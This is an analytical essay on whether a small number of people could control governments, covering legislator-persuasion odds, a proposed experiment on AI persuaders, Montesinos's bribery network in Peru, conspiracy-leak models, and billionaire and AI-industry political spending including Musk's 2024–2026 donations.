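Suppose a faction has 51 seats in a parliament of 120. It needs 61 to govern, so ten of its 69 opponents must switch sides. If each opponent independently has a 15 percent chance of switching, about ten will switch on average, and the faction has a 60 percent chance of getting at least ten. If each has a 5 percent chance, the average falls to between three and four, and the faction's chance of success falls to 0.2 percent. Reducing each opponent's chance of switching to a third makes success about 270 times less likely.

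None of the field experiments measured the chance that a legislator would change sides. Inviting a mayor to the session and sending a staff member to brief a legislator each had an estimated effect of about 4 points, on much easier requests. Limited access lowers the odds further, because if one office in eight grants a senior meeting, a persuader would have to convince two in five of the people he met to reach 5 percent overall. The 48 percent of opponents who came to support a proposal after talking to AI is not a suitable estimate either, because those people changed a survey answer rather than their party.

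Choosing targets well can make a large difference. A persuader who ignored 49 of the opponents and had an even chance with each of the other 20 would win over at least ten 59 percent of the time, almost as often as one who had a 15 percent chance with all 69. He could also give each more time, and fewer people would know what he was attempting. But he needs enough members who might switch. An average chance of 5 percent could mean that seven members are undecided and the other 62 will never switch, in which case he cannot win over ten however well he chooses.

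Legislators also influence one another. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used field experiments to study how they learn from staff briefings, from cues given by colleagues and from discussion in groups. If legislators follow their colleagues, their decisions are not independent, and the odds change again:

| How the 69 opponents decide | Chance of success at 15 percent | Chance of success at 5 percent |
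|---|---|---|
| Each person independently | 60% | 0.2% |
| Six blocs of ten and one of nine, each bloc independently | 62% | 26% |
| All 69 together | 15% | 5% |

When individuals are hard to persuade, blocs help the persuader a lot, because he needs to win only one bloc of ten. If everyone moves together, his chance of success is the chance of persuading the whole group. That raises his chances when individuals are hard to persuade, but lowers them when individuals are fairly easy to persuade, because he can no longer rely on winning ten out of 69 separately. The bloc figures assume that a bloc's leader is as easy to persuade as an ordinary member, which may be too optimistic.

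All of these odds are for persuasion alone. Bribery and blackmail can change a vote without changing anyone's mind.

### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive test would use sitting legislators and civil servants, including party leaders, who have real decisions to make. Researchers would randomly assign each official to an AI persuader, a professional lobbyist, a trusted staff member or no one. The proposals would include some that the official's party opposed as well as cheap, uncontroversial ones. The main outcome would be recorded votes and signed orders, tracked for at least a year.

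Researchers would need about 430 officials in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in switching from 5 to 10 percent, by the usual statistical standard. Comparing two groups would therefore take about 860 officials, nearly twice the membership of the US House of Representatives. Because colleagues talk to one another, researchers would also have to randomly assign whole party groups or committees in some legislatures, which would increase the number further.

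Measuring control would require repeated attempts to persuade the same officials. The persuader would seek one contested decision, then another on an unrelated subject, while an equally capable opponent argued the other side. If a different 10 percent of officials gave way each time, the persuader would have only influence. He would be starting to control officials if the same ones kept giving way, even after their party and the press had objected.

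Researchers could hardly run the whole experiment ethically. Officials who knew about it would probably be on their guard, and deceiving officials would mean interfering with real laws. Researchers could test persuasion on minor decisions with the officials' consent, but people may give way on those because little depends on them.

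## Peru under Montesinos: how a captured government was held together and how it fell

In 2000, President Alberto Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Peru's Congress. As in the example above, the government needed at least ten of the 69 opposition legislators to change sides for a majority. Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, bribed twelve opposition members to join the president's party and paid five more to stay in their own parties as informants.

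Montesinos also kept unusually good records. He demanded receipts, made people sign contracts and filmed many of the meetings where he handed over cash. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records, along with testimony and interviews, to work out what he paid politicians, judges and the news media between 1998 and 2000.

Fujimori had won the presidency in 1990 as a newcomer without a real party, during hyperinflation and a war against the Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. Montesinos was a former officer whom the army had discharged on charges of selling secrets to the United States, but he still had the military contacts that Fujimori lacked. In 1992 Fujimori closed Congress and suspended the constitution, which helped him gain control of the judges. He won again when elections resumed in 1995, after the economy had recovered and the police had captured the insurgents'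 leader. By 1998 Montesinos's main aim was to get Fujimori a third term, which the constitution did not allow.

### What the network cost

Montesinos needed only some of the legislators and judges, but he needed every television channel with a large audience.

| Who could check the government | How many Montesinos needed | Typical payment per month | Total per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition legislators | 10 of 69 | $5,000 to $20,000 | Under $300,000 |
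| Judges | 3 of 5 on the Supreme Court, and a friendly judge for each sensitive case | $5,000 to $10,000 for senior judges | About $250,000 |
| Television owners | All the widely watched channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million for the main ones | Over $3 million |

The total for judges is partly a guess. McMillan and Zoido found receipts totaling about $100,000 a month and assumed typical payments for another 26 judges.

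Some of the president's own allies expected money too. Six members of his party received a combined $103,000 a month, and his last prime minister confessed to taking an extra $30,000 a month. Counting only the votes a leader lacks can therefore understate the cost of a majority, because his existing supporters may also want to be paid.

The politicians, judges, media owners and editors in McMillan and Zoido's lists, together with the 17 top military commanders, total about a hundred people. But many more faced criminal charges for belonging to Montesinos's network. McMillan and Zoido put the number at over 1,400 in an April 2004 draft and at about 1,600 in the published article.

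If controlling each of 97 governments took a network of 1,600 people, the total would be about 155,000, or 64 times the count of 2,425 ministers. A few thousand people might be enough to control one country the size of Peru, which had 28 million people at the time, but the Peruvian case gives little support to the idea that they could control most of the world.

### Why legislators were cheap and television was expensive

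If Montesinos had bought exactly ten votes, the government would have had 61, and any one of the ten could have demanded more money by threatening to leave and end its majority. With twelve, the government had 63 votes, so three people would have had to leave together to end the majority. Montesinos could refuse anyone who asked for too much, and he had 52 other opposition members to approach.

Buying two more votes than he needed probably saved Montesinos money. The nine switchers whose monthly payments are known received an average of $20,000 each, so twelve at that price would have cost $240,000 a month. If he had bought only ten, he would have needed every one of them, and each could have demanded more. At anything above $24,000 each, the ten would have cost more than the twelve.

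McMillan and Zoido explain this with a 1996 bargaining model by Lars Stole and Jeffrey Zwiebel. As they apply it, the buyer does best to recruit a few more legislators than he needs, so that he doesn't depend on any one of them. Each then gets only slightly more than the value he puts on his own integrity. In practice, some legislators haggled. Montesinos described offering one congressman $5,000 a month, hearing that it would last him a week, and settling on $20,000. Another member got $50,000 after three weeks of talks in which her husband, a mayor, advised her.

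A single independent channel with a large audience could damage the government however many others Montesinos had bought. Spare channels would therefore not have helped him in the same way, and every owner could demand a large share of what control was worth to him. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, was paid $1.5 million a month, about five times as much as all the opposition politicians together.

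In return, the owners gave up control of their news. Channel 2's contract paid it $500,000 a month and let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired. The channel needed his written approval to show anything about a candidate for president or Congress. McMillan said in an interview for Felch and Montgomery's *Vladimiro Montesinos and the Art of the Bribe* that Montesinos wrote some of the news stories himself.

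He could also take a channel away from its owner, but this provoked a backlash in Peru and abroad. In 1997 Channel 2 reported that his income far exceeded his government salary. The government stripped the channel's main owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship. Because foreigners could not legally own a channel, a cooperative judge then gave control of it to minority shareholders. People demonstrated in Lima, the Catholic bishops protested and the US House of Representatives condemned Peru. Ivcher later said he had turned down a $19 million bribe six months before he lost his citizenship.

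McMillan and Zoido conclude from the size of the bribes that television was the strongest check on the government. The bribes alone don't show this, because their size also depended on how many people were selling. A majority in Congress might have been worth as much to Montesinos as all of television but cost him far less, since he needed only ten of 69 possible sellers. Television owners were also much richer than judges or legislators, so a few thousand dollars would hardly have tempted them.

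### How the checks reinforced one another

McMillan and Zoido have a second reason for thinking that television mattered most. They argue that the other checks depended on it. Let V(M, J) be the value of control to Montesinos, where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J is the same for the judges. The two checks reinforce each other if controlling both is worth more than the sum of controlling each alone:

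V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) + V(0, 1).

Suppose controlling both the media and the judges is worth 100 to Montesinos, controlling only the media is worth 60, and controlling only the judges is worth nothing, which is the pattern they propose. Controlling the judges then adds 40 if he already controls the media, but nothing if he doesn't.

Several events in Peru fit the idea that losing one check weakened the others. A judge helped the government take Channel 2 from Ivcher. Judges on the National Elections Board hurt the opposition by letting Fujimori run for a third term despite the constitution. When an opposition candidate gave a press conference, the bribed channels ignored it, and Montesinos said it "never existed". Honest judges could not easily expose corrupt ones, because few news outlets would have reported what they said and the tabloids would have attacked them.

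The judges seem to have been useful even on their own, since the ruling on a third term would have helped Fujimori even with a free press. But Montesinos probably could not have kept control of the government without also controlling television. Weingast argued that citizens resist together only when each expects the others to join in. When an abuse is reported on television, millions of people learn of it and know that everyone else has heard too.

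### What kept the members loyal

No court would have enforced a contract for bribes, so Montesinos had to give people other reasons to keep their promises. He usually paid in monthly instalments. One congressman signed a pledge to support the president's party for a five-year term and take instructions directly from Montesinos. At $20,000 a month, the congressman would receive $1.2 million over the term if he stayed loyal.

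The bribes also gave Montesinos and the recipients a hold over each other, since either could report the other for a crime. The films strengthened Montesinos's hold because they proved that the recipients had taken his money. They could also ruin President Fujimori, who therefore could not safely dismiss him. But Montesinos appeared in the films himself, so releasing them would have ruined him too.

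Montesinos tapped the telephones of allies and enemies, and watched live video from hidden cameras in Congress, the courts and the presidential palace. He blackmailed some people with films of their sexual affairs. Army officers needed his approval for promotion. By 2000 his appointees held all 17 top military posts, and 13 of them had been his classmates as cadets.

Montesinos ran death squads, mostly against peasants and students, but claimed to avoid violence because its drawbacks were too great. When a subordinate suggested threatening to kill Ivcher, Montesinos called the idea madness. McMillan and Zoido think he may have worried that threats against prominent people would make others unwilling to deal with him.

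### One tape and one cable channel

On 14 September 2000 an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played a film at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying Alberto Kouri, another opposition congressman, $15,000 to change sides. Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, had taken the film from his office. Olivera had obtained it together with Luis Iberico, a congressman and former television journalist. Montesinos had once paid Channel 9 $50,000 to fire Iberico and a colleague.

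Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and warned them that they would fall with him. But he had never bribed Channel N, a cable channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers, and it showed the film again and again. Activists put up large screens in the streets for people who could not afford a subscription. The other channels soon broadcast the film too, perhaps because so many people already knew about it.

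Channel N belonged to *El Comercio*, a financially healthy newspaper whose owners valued its reputation, so Montesinos might not have been able to buy it. He also seems to have thought he didn't need to. In one recording he dismissed *El Comercio*'s print run of 80,000 and said he was worried about Channel 4, which reached two million people. Channel N was small, but it mattered because other people could spread what it showed.

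Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Venezuela arrested Montesinos and returned him to Peru, where a court convicted him of usurping authority. He faced more than 50 other charges.

The monthly payments that had kept people loyal would also have made the collapse faster. A legislator paid $20,000 a month stood to lose $1.2 million if he expected the government to last five years, but only $20,000 if he expected it to fall within a month. Montesinos could likewise use the films to keep people silent only while they believed that silence would protect them. Once the government was falling, they had more to gain from cooperating with prosecutors, and some of his subordinates testified against him in exchange for shorter sentences.

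Exposure does not always bring down a government. In Ukraine, also in 2000, an opposition politician released secret recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma could be heard ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in power. McMillan and Zoido suggest that Fujimori was more vulnerable because economic growth had fallen to 1.2 percent a year, people had already taken to the streets over a rigged election, and viewers could see the bribe being paid. These explanations are plausible, but two cases are too few to show which mattered most.

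### How far Peru supports the claim

The Peruvian case shows that one person can direct most of a state's institutions by influencing a fairly small number of people. But Montesinos started from inside the government, running an intelligence service with a secret budget, and other agencies gave him about $750,000 a month in unrecorded cash. He could offer army promotions, favourable court rulings and government advertising, and the state could revoke the citizenship of someone who refused to cooperate.

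Those powers may have mattered more than the money. The bribes in the table cost roughly $3.5 million a month, or a little over $40 million a year. Many rich people could have afforded that, but few could have matched Montesinos's powers. One channel's owner, for example, fired a popular commentator in return for help with his business and with the courts.

Montesinos also relied on a president who had won elections. Voters had given Fujimori's party 51 seats in Congress, so Montesinos had to buy only ten of the 61 votes needed for a majority. Without the party, he would have had to win over all 61 members. He also benefited from Fujimori's popularity, which came from low inflation and the defeat of the insurgents.

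Montesinos may not have been in sole charge. He boasted that Fujimori was "completely malleable". After the government fell, Fujimori claimed not to have known what Montesinos was doing, which McMillan and Zoido find implausible. Each man could ruin the other, and Montesinos's authority depended on Fujimori's office, so the two may have controlled the government together. They also had American support, and the CIA reportedly paid Montesinos millions of dollars.

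The legislators bought to form a majority in Congress signed in April and May 2000, and Olivera showed the film that September. Those few months are too short a period to show whether the legislators would have voted as instructed for five years, or against the wishes of their own voters.

### Would 1,400 people normally keep a secret?

A group of 1,400 seems too large to keep any secret for long. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), David Robert Grimes tried to calculate how quickly a conspiracy of a given size would leak. He wanted to test claims that would require huge numbers of people to stay silent, such as the claim that NASA faked the moon landings.

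Let N be the number of people involved and p the chance that any one of them exposes the secret in a year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody does so in a year is (1 − p) raised to the power N. Grimes subtracts this from 1 and treats the result as a constant yearly rate of failure. The chance of exposure within t years is then

L = 1 − e^(−t[1 − (1 − p)^N]).

The number of people has to stay the same for this version of the formula to hold, as Grimes noted in a *Correction* (2016).

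He estimated p from three conspiracies that had come to light, assuming that each had been at least 50 percent likely to fail by the time it did. The last column applies each rate to 1,400 people over three years.

| Conspiracy | People, by Grimes's estimate | Years before exposure | Leak rate per person per year | Risk for 1,400 people over three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency (NSA) | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million | 1.7% |
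| Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million | 1.7% |
| Unsound forensic evidence at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million | 58% |

Grimes used the lowest leak rate for his main results, to favor the conspirators. At that rate, Montesinos's network had a 98 percent chance of lasting three years without exposure. With 1,600 people, the risk of exposure in that time rises to 1.9 percent at the lowest rate and 62 percent at the highest.

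The collapse is about 34 times more likely under the highest rate than under the lowest, though a single collapse does not prove that a 1.7 percent risk was wrong. Applying Grimes's method to Peru gives a rate of at least 188 in a million, about 46 times his lowest.

One reason is that the lowest rate comes from counting far too many people. Grimes divided the risk among all 30,000 employees of the NSA, though he acknowledged that many probably did not know about the programme. If only 1,000 had known, the rate would be 30 times higher. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that the size of an institution is a poor guide to the size of a conspiracy within it. The 1,400 Peruvians faced charges for their own part in the network, so their number is a much closer match for N, though many may have known only about their own deals.

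People also differ in how likely they are to talk. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* describes the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea of "defectibility", which is high when a conspirator has little to lose and much to gain by defecting. Montesinos's recruits had joined largely for money, so another offer might have tempted them, although defecting meant admitting to a crime. Some could also reveal more than others, since a judge could describe one envelope of cash but the bookkeeper could take a film from the office.

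The model assumes that any leak ends the conspiracy, and this is its biggest problem in Peru. In Fujimori's first year, retired generals told American intelligence officers that the intelligence service was in effect running the state. Channel 2 reported on Montesinos's income in 1997, and independent newspapers accused the government of corruption for years. None of this brought the government down. Hagen gives a similar example from the NSA case, where Edward Snowden's documents had a much greater effect than earlier warnings from other insiders with less proof.

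Montesinos's network therefore leaked more often than the lowest leak rate in Grimes's model predicts, but it also survived leaks that would end a conspiracy in that model. It depended less on complete secrecy than on keeping clear proof from a large audience.

The formula also gives odd results for very large groups. Its yearly rate cannot exceed 1, so even a million conspirators would have at least a 37 percent chance of lasting a year, however likely each was to talk. This limit matters little for Peru, since using N times p as the yearly rate would raise the highest estimate for 1,400 people only from 58 to 64 percent.

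### The Guptas and Plahotniuc

The Gupta brothers, who ran a business empire, influenced the South African government without holding public office. A commission of inquiry led by the judge Raymond Zondo found that President Jacob Zuma had helped them by removing officials who stood in their way. State companies gave valuable contracts to businesses linked to the family. The commission, which completed its report in 2022, also accepted evidence from Mcebisi Jonas, a deputy finance minister, that one of the brothers had offered him the post of finance minister and 600 million rand in 2015. Jonas refused. The Guptas and Zuma have denied wrongdoing.

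Because the Guptas worked through President Zuma, they did not have to win over most of the legislature themselves. But when Zuma replaced his finance minister with a little-known legislator in December 2015, pressure from the markets and his own party made him reverse the appointment within days. Courts and independent journalists also continued to work against the Guptas. The family had a great deal of influence over appointments and contracts, but never had Montesinos's control over television and the courts.

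Vladimir Plahotniuc came closer to that in Moldova. His own party could put its people into government, so he did not need an elected president to act for him. He also depended less on secrecy than Montesinos did. He kept power for years while analysts and foreign officials openly described his role, and his fall did not follow a leak like the one in Peru.

All three cases depended on people who had won elections. The Guptas lost their protector, Zuma, in 2018 when his party forced him to resign, and Plahotniuc lost power when his partners in parliament changed sides. Someone who works through a president or a party needs fewer followers, but can lose a lot when that one relationship fails.

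### Networks that nobody has exposed

Researchers can study these cases only because the people involved lost power or were exposed. Networks that remain hidden may be better at keeping secrets, so the known ones could give a misleading picture of how long such control usually lasts.

Suppose there are 100 secret networks. Half are careless and have a 20 percent chance of exposure each year, while the other half are careful and have a 1 percent chance. After ten years, about 45 of the careless networks and five of the careful ones will have been exposed. A researcher who studied only those 50 would think that nine in ten networks were careless, when only half were. About 45 of the 50 networks still hidden would be careful.

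Grimes accepted that using exposed conspiracies might make his leak rates too high. He thought his other cautious assumptions more than made up for this, but nobody can check, because we don't know how many conspiracies have stayed secret. Hagen also points out that some conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose. Montesinos, for example, had already secured Fujimori's third term when Channel N showed the film.

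Some of the missing cases would weaken the claim that one person could control a government. Many would-be patrons probably tried to buy a legislature and failed so early that nobody noticed. If researchers could count those attempts, capturing a government might look much harder than the few successful cases suggest.

The surviving evidence may also exaggerate the importance of bribes. McMillan and Zoido could compare prices because Montesinos kept receipts. A patron who relied on friendships, appointments and favours would leave fewer documents for a prosecutor to find, and much of what he did might be legal.

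## How concentrated political influence is today

Even without records of a patron's payments, researchers can look for unequal influence by comparing what different groups want with what the government then does. In the United States, they can also count much of what rich people give to political campaigns, because the law requires most donors to report it.

### What affluent Americans want and what they get

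In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), the political scientists Gilens and Page examined 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002. Each asked whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in federal policy. They estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile, who earn more than nine in ten Americans do. They then checked whether the government made the change within four years.

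They also scored where powerful interest groups stood on each change. They counted the groups on each side, counting those with mild views as half, then added one to each total and subtracted the logarithm of the opponents' total from the logarithm of the supporters'. With five groups strongly against a change and none for it, the score is ln 1 − ln 6, or −1.79. A sixth strong opponent lowers it only to −1.95, because they assumed that each extra group on the same side adds less than the one before.

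When Gilens and Page tested each group separately, support from middle-income citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted policy. When they put all three into one regression, the coefficient for middle-income citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03, while the one for affluent citizens fell only from 0.81 to 0.76. The table shows the chance that the government adopts a change when one group's support varies and the other two are neutral. For citizens, low support means 20% are in favour and high support means 80% are.

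| Whose support varies | Chance of adoption with low support | Chance with high support |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | About 30% | About 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens have little or no influence of their own, and often get what they want only because affluent people want it too. Business groups had more influence in total than groups with a mass membership, such as unions, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in a typical dispute.

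Even if this is right, it is far from control by a few people. The affluent citizens in the study had a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars, and more than 20 million Americans were at least that well off. Gilens and Page argue that the truly rich want similar things to the affluent, because the views of the top 2 percent in a 2011 survey correlated at 0.91 with those of the top 10 percent. But the top 2 percent make up a fifth of the top 10 percent, which raises the correlation. Even when affluent citizens and interest groups both strongly favoured a change, the government adopted it only 56 percent of the time.

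### How often the rich and the middle disagree

Several critics have reanalysed the same data. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien, in *When do the Rich Win?*, found that majorities of affluent and middle-income respondents agreed on 1,594 of the 1,779 questions, about 90 percent. The other 185 questions can be used to see which group gets its way when they disagree.

| Who favoured the change | Proposals | Adopted | Not adopted |
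|---|---|---|---|
| The middle but not the rich | 78 | 20 (the middle won) | 58 (the rich won) |
| The rich but not the middle | 107 | 40 (the rich won) | 67 (the middle won) |

The rich won 98 times, or 53 percent, and the middle won 87 times. This nearly even split slightly understates the advantage of the rich. Most proposals fail, which favors whoever opposes a change, and the middle was more often the opponent. The government adopted 60 of the 185 proposals, or 32 percent. If every proposal had the same chance of adoption regardless of who supported it, the middle would have won about 98 times and the rich about 87. The rich therefore won about 11 more disputes than expected, or one every two years. The result is on the edge of statistical significance.

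The rich won some liberal policy changes as well as conservative ones. Branham and colleagues counted 15 conservative and eight liberal changes that passed despite middle-class opposition. The liberal changes included access to the abortion pill RU-486.

Bashir (2015) explains how the regression could have made the middle look powerless. The preferences of the middle and the rich have a correlation of 0.78, even after Gilens and Page's correction for survey error. When two groups' preferences are this similar, it is hard to separate their influence, and a few chance disagreements can decide the result. Bashir generated artificial data in which the middle's true coefficient was about 0.4, more than half that of the rich. In more than 20 percent of trials, Gilens and Page's method estimated the middle's coefficient as essentially zero.

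Enns argues in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* that a politician who listens only to the rich can still end up with the middle's priorities. In his example, 72 percent of middle-income people and 60 percent of the rich want more money for schools, while 52 percent and 40 percent want a higher minimum wage. The groups differ by 12 points on both issues, but both groups favor school funding more. In the real data, the two groups' support correlated at 0.68 even on the questions where they differed by more than 10 points.

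Gilens and Page have good replies. The disputed questions included important ones about taxes, trade and corporate regulation, so a few losses could matter a great deal. Counting majorities also ignores how strongly each group feels. Branham and colleagues themselves report that when both groups agreed, the government was about 10 points more likely to follow them if the rich felt more strongly. In a later article on Election Law Blog, Gilens and Page restated their finding that less well-off Americans have essentially no influence. But *The Political Representation of Economic Interests*, which also uses data on taxes and spending, concludes that the middle class has kept its power even as inequality has risen.

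The evidence fits a moderate advantage for the affluent better than it fits domination by them. None of it measures what any one person wanted, so it can't show whether a single donor got his way.

### Who gives the money

Campaign donations are far more concentrated than income. A *New York Times* analysis, republished by Reader Supported News as *The Scale of Billionaires’ Campaign Donations Is Overwhelming U.S. Politics*, found that 300 billionaires and their close relatives gave more than $3 billion in the 2024 federal elections, or 19 percent of all contributions. Their share was 0.3 percent five presidential elections earlier.

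These families gave an average of $10 million each, about as much as 100,000 typical donors combined, but the largest donors gave much more. *Billionaires Buying Elections*, by Americans for Tax Fairness, a group that campaigns for higher taxes on the rich, reports that the top 100 donor families gave $2.6 billion. If the two counts are comparable, those 100 gave about $26 million each and the other 200 about $2 million each.

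Much of the growth followed the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, which removed limits on independent political spending by companies and unions. In 2024 a person could give a candidate only $3,300 per election, according to USAFacts' *Who's funding the 2024 election?*, but could give any amount to a super PAC. A super PAC is a committee that may spend without limit if it doesn't coordinate with candidates.

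Donations in the 2026 midterms broke midterm records. *Billionaires Buying Elections* (Welch, 2026) counted more than $1.7 billion from 170 billionaire families by 28 August, compared with $1 billion in the whole 2022 cycle. *Big Changes to Makeup of the Biggest Midterm Donors* (Brunet, 2026) found that giving by the 40 largest midterm donors was larger, less transparent and more Republican than before *Citizens United*. Cryptocurrency interests had joined the list, and labour unions had dropped off it.

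However, the donors did not all want the same thing. *Meet the megadonors pouring more than $1.3 billion into the 2026 election* (The Spokesman-Review, 2026) reports a *Washington Post* count of top donors up to June. Republican-leaning donors gave $880 million, Democratic-leaning donors gave $290 million, and special interests and donors who supported both parties gave $200 million. George Soros, a Democratic donor, gave $102 million through two organisations. Republican-leaning donors gave far more, but a few hundred families who spend against one another are not under one person's control.

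It is also hard to know what the money achieves. Lake (2026), in *Billionaires are flooding the midterms with cash*, reports that the bigger spender wins up to 90 percent of the time, but strategists in both parties say that money follows likely winners more than it creates them. According to Scholars Strategy Network's *America's Politicians are Listening to the Rich*, Sheldon Adelson's $20 million did not win Newt Gingrich the Republican nomination in 2012, and Linda McMahon spent $100 million of her own money without winning a Senate seat. McMahon did reach high office in 2025, when President Trump appointed her education secretary.

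### Committees funded by AI companies and investors

AI companies and their investors began spending heavily on politics this election cycle. In August 2025 a new super PAC, Leading the Future, started with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It supports light national rules for AI in place of stricter state laws. In February 2026 the AI developer Anthropic said it would give $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour stronger safeguards.

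Some of the industry's money, then, was opposing the rest on how strictly to regulate AI, as pluralists would expect. But the companies might not offset one another on questions where they agree, such as permission to build data centres. A committee can also have influence without electing many people. Legislators who see it spend millions against a colleague who wrote an AI law may decide not to write one themselves, and that effect won't appear in voting records.

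These sums were still smaller than Elon Musk's donations in the same cycle. Leading the Future's initial $100 million was less than a quarter of what he gave.

### Musk's money and his months in government

Few people in any democracy have had as many routes to influence at once as Elon Musk. He is the world's richest person, runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and controls the social network X and the chatbot Grok, whose answers have sometimes followed his opinions.

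Elon Musk spent about $290 million in 2024, of which more than $250 million went to Donald Trump and allied committees, according to OpenSecrets figures reported in Common Dreams. Trump won, but nobody can say whether he would have lost without Musk's money. Musk's spending was about a tenth of all billionaires' political contributions and about 2 percent of contributions from all donors.

In December 2024, before he had any government post, Musk helped stop a bipartisan spending bill in Congress but could not get its replacement passed. He attacked the bill in a long series of posts on X, Trump came out against it too, and Republican leaders dropped it. Trump and Musk then supported a replacement that would have suspended the limit on government debt, but the House rejected it, with 38 Republicans voting against. Congress finally passed a version without the change to the debt limit.

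In January 2025 Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency, or DOGE, to cut spending and staff, and Musk led it. A White House official told a court that Musk had no formal authority to make government decisions himself and could only advise the president. But his team moved into agencies' offices and computer systems, and the agencies cancelled contracts and dismissed staff. In March the secretary of state said the government was ending 83 percent of programmes at USAID, the foreign aid agency, which closed as a separate body in July. The federal civilian workforce shrank by roughly a tenth during the year.

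Musk probably made these large changes happen faster, but he was not the only person who wanted them. Trump's budget director, Russell Vought, had long argued for a smaller civil service, and the cuts continued after Musk left. When cabinet members complained about Musk in March, Trump told them that they, not Musk, were in charge of their own staff. If Musk had controlled the agencies, his departure should have changed their direction more than it did.

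Musk also fell far short of his main goal. He had spoken of saving $2 trillion, but in July 2025 Congress enacted only about $9 billion in cuts, less than 0.5 percent of that amount. Total federal spending rose that year.

### The break with the president

Musk, the Republican Party's largest donor and the owner of a social network, left the government at the end of May 2025. Within days he was attacking Trump's main tax and spending bill, which he said would add far too much to the national debt. He publicly promised to fund challengers against every Republican who voted for it. The bill still passed, by 218 votes to 214 in the House and 51 to 50 in the Senate, where the vice-president broke a tie. Two more Republicans in the House or one more in the Senate could have defeated it.

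This vote is about as clear a test of control as real politics provides, because Musk stated his position beforehand, the president opposed him, and the result was close enough that one person could have changed it. It was only one vote, and Musk may have influenced many less visible decisions, but he would have won it if he had controlled the legislature.

The dispute also showed how much Musk depended on the president. Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies. In July Musk announced a new political party, the America Party, but by December he was again donating large sums to help Republicans, according to NDTV Profit's *Elon Musk's Sarcastic Comment As Republicans Lose Control Of US House* (2026). He had got most of his power over the government through one elected man, as the Guptas had in South Africa. Unlike Montesinos, he seems to have had no way to stop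 that man from dismissing him.

### The 2026 midterms

In May 2025, weeks after the candidate he supported had lost an expensive race for the Wisconsin Supreme Court, Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending, but he went on to spend more. By late July 2026, he had given about $90 million towards the midterms. In October, ABC News' *Elon Musk quietly becomes biggest known donor in midterm contests* (2026) reported that he had given more than $276 million since July. *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats* (Mesa, 2026) puts the total at $445.6 million by 14 October, based on federal filings.

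*'I've done enough'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a *New York Times* count that includes state filings reached $474 million, a record for someone not on the ballot. Both figures are probably too low, because the federal records stop in mid-October and some groups don't disclose their donors. About 87 percent of the larger total went to three super PACs, including one Musk founded.

On 3 November Democrats won both houses of Congress. The next morning, El Cronista's *Elon Musk spent $474 million to keep Congress Republican* (2026) reported that Democrats had at least 54 Senate seats and 231 House seats, with some races uncalled. To keep both houses, Republicans would have needed at least four more Senate seats and 14 more House seats. Of 106 congressional candidates supported by Musk or groups he funded, 44 had already lost and at least 19 had won.

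Musk spent the most in Texas, about $224 million, nearly all of it to help the Republican Ken Paxton win a Senate seat. The Democrat, James Talarico, won by 55.1 percent to 43 percent in a state that Trump had carried by double digits two years earlier. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, also lost, although Musk had given him $5 million.

PBS News' *Elon Musk gambled $445 million to boost Republicans in the midterms* (2026) called this the worst return on investment of the midterms. The results do not prove that the money had no effect. Paxton might have lost by more without it, and because super PACs spend most where their candidates are in danger, many of those candidates can lose even when the spending helps. Many of the uncalled races were presumably close, and they could improve Musk's record. But Republicans will not keep control of Congress, which was his goal.

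Musk could easily afford to try again. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk's $445 million political gamble backfires as Democrats win big* (2026) describes him as the world's first trillionaire. Spending $445 million out of a trillion dollars is proportionally the same as spending $89 out of $200,000. Musk was therefore limited by how little his money could change when voters had turned against the party he supported, rather than by how much money he had.

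The defeat may also weaken the influence Musk already had, because a donor who openly takes one side gives the other side a reason to act against him when it wins. According to Hindustan Times, Democrats are preparing to examine his work at DOGE and his companies, which do billions of dollars of business with the federal government. Mint's *Elon Musk spent $224 million to influence Texas Senate race* (2026) reports that the governor-elect of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, wants to stop new data centres until the state has passed laws on them, which could obstruct his plans for AI there.

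### Rupert Murdoch and British governments

Critics have long said that Rupert Murdoch, whose company owned *The Sun*, *The Times* and a large share of the broadcaster BSkyB, directed British governments of both parties. Lance Price, who worked in Tony Blair's press office, wrote that Murdoch seemed like "the 24th member of the cabinet".

The best evidence for this is former prime minister John Major's 2012 testimony to the Leveson Inquiry into the British press. Major said that Murdoch had asked him over dinner in February 1997 to change his policy on Europe, and had said that his papers would not support the government otherwise. Major did not change it, and *The Sun* backed Labour the next month. Murdoch had told the same inquiry that he had never asked a prime minister for anything.

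*The Sun* seems to have changed how some people voted. Aaron Reeves, Martin McKee and David Stuckler estimated in 2016 that its support gained Labour about 525,000 votes in 1997, and that its return to the Conservatives gained them about 550,000 in 2010. But Labour won by 3.9 million votes in 1997, and would still have won by almost 2.9 million if all 525,000 had gone to the Conservatives instead. Labour had also been far ahead in the polls for more than two years before *The Sun* switched, so Murdoch may have backed Labour because it was already likely to win.

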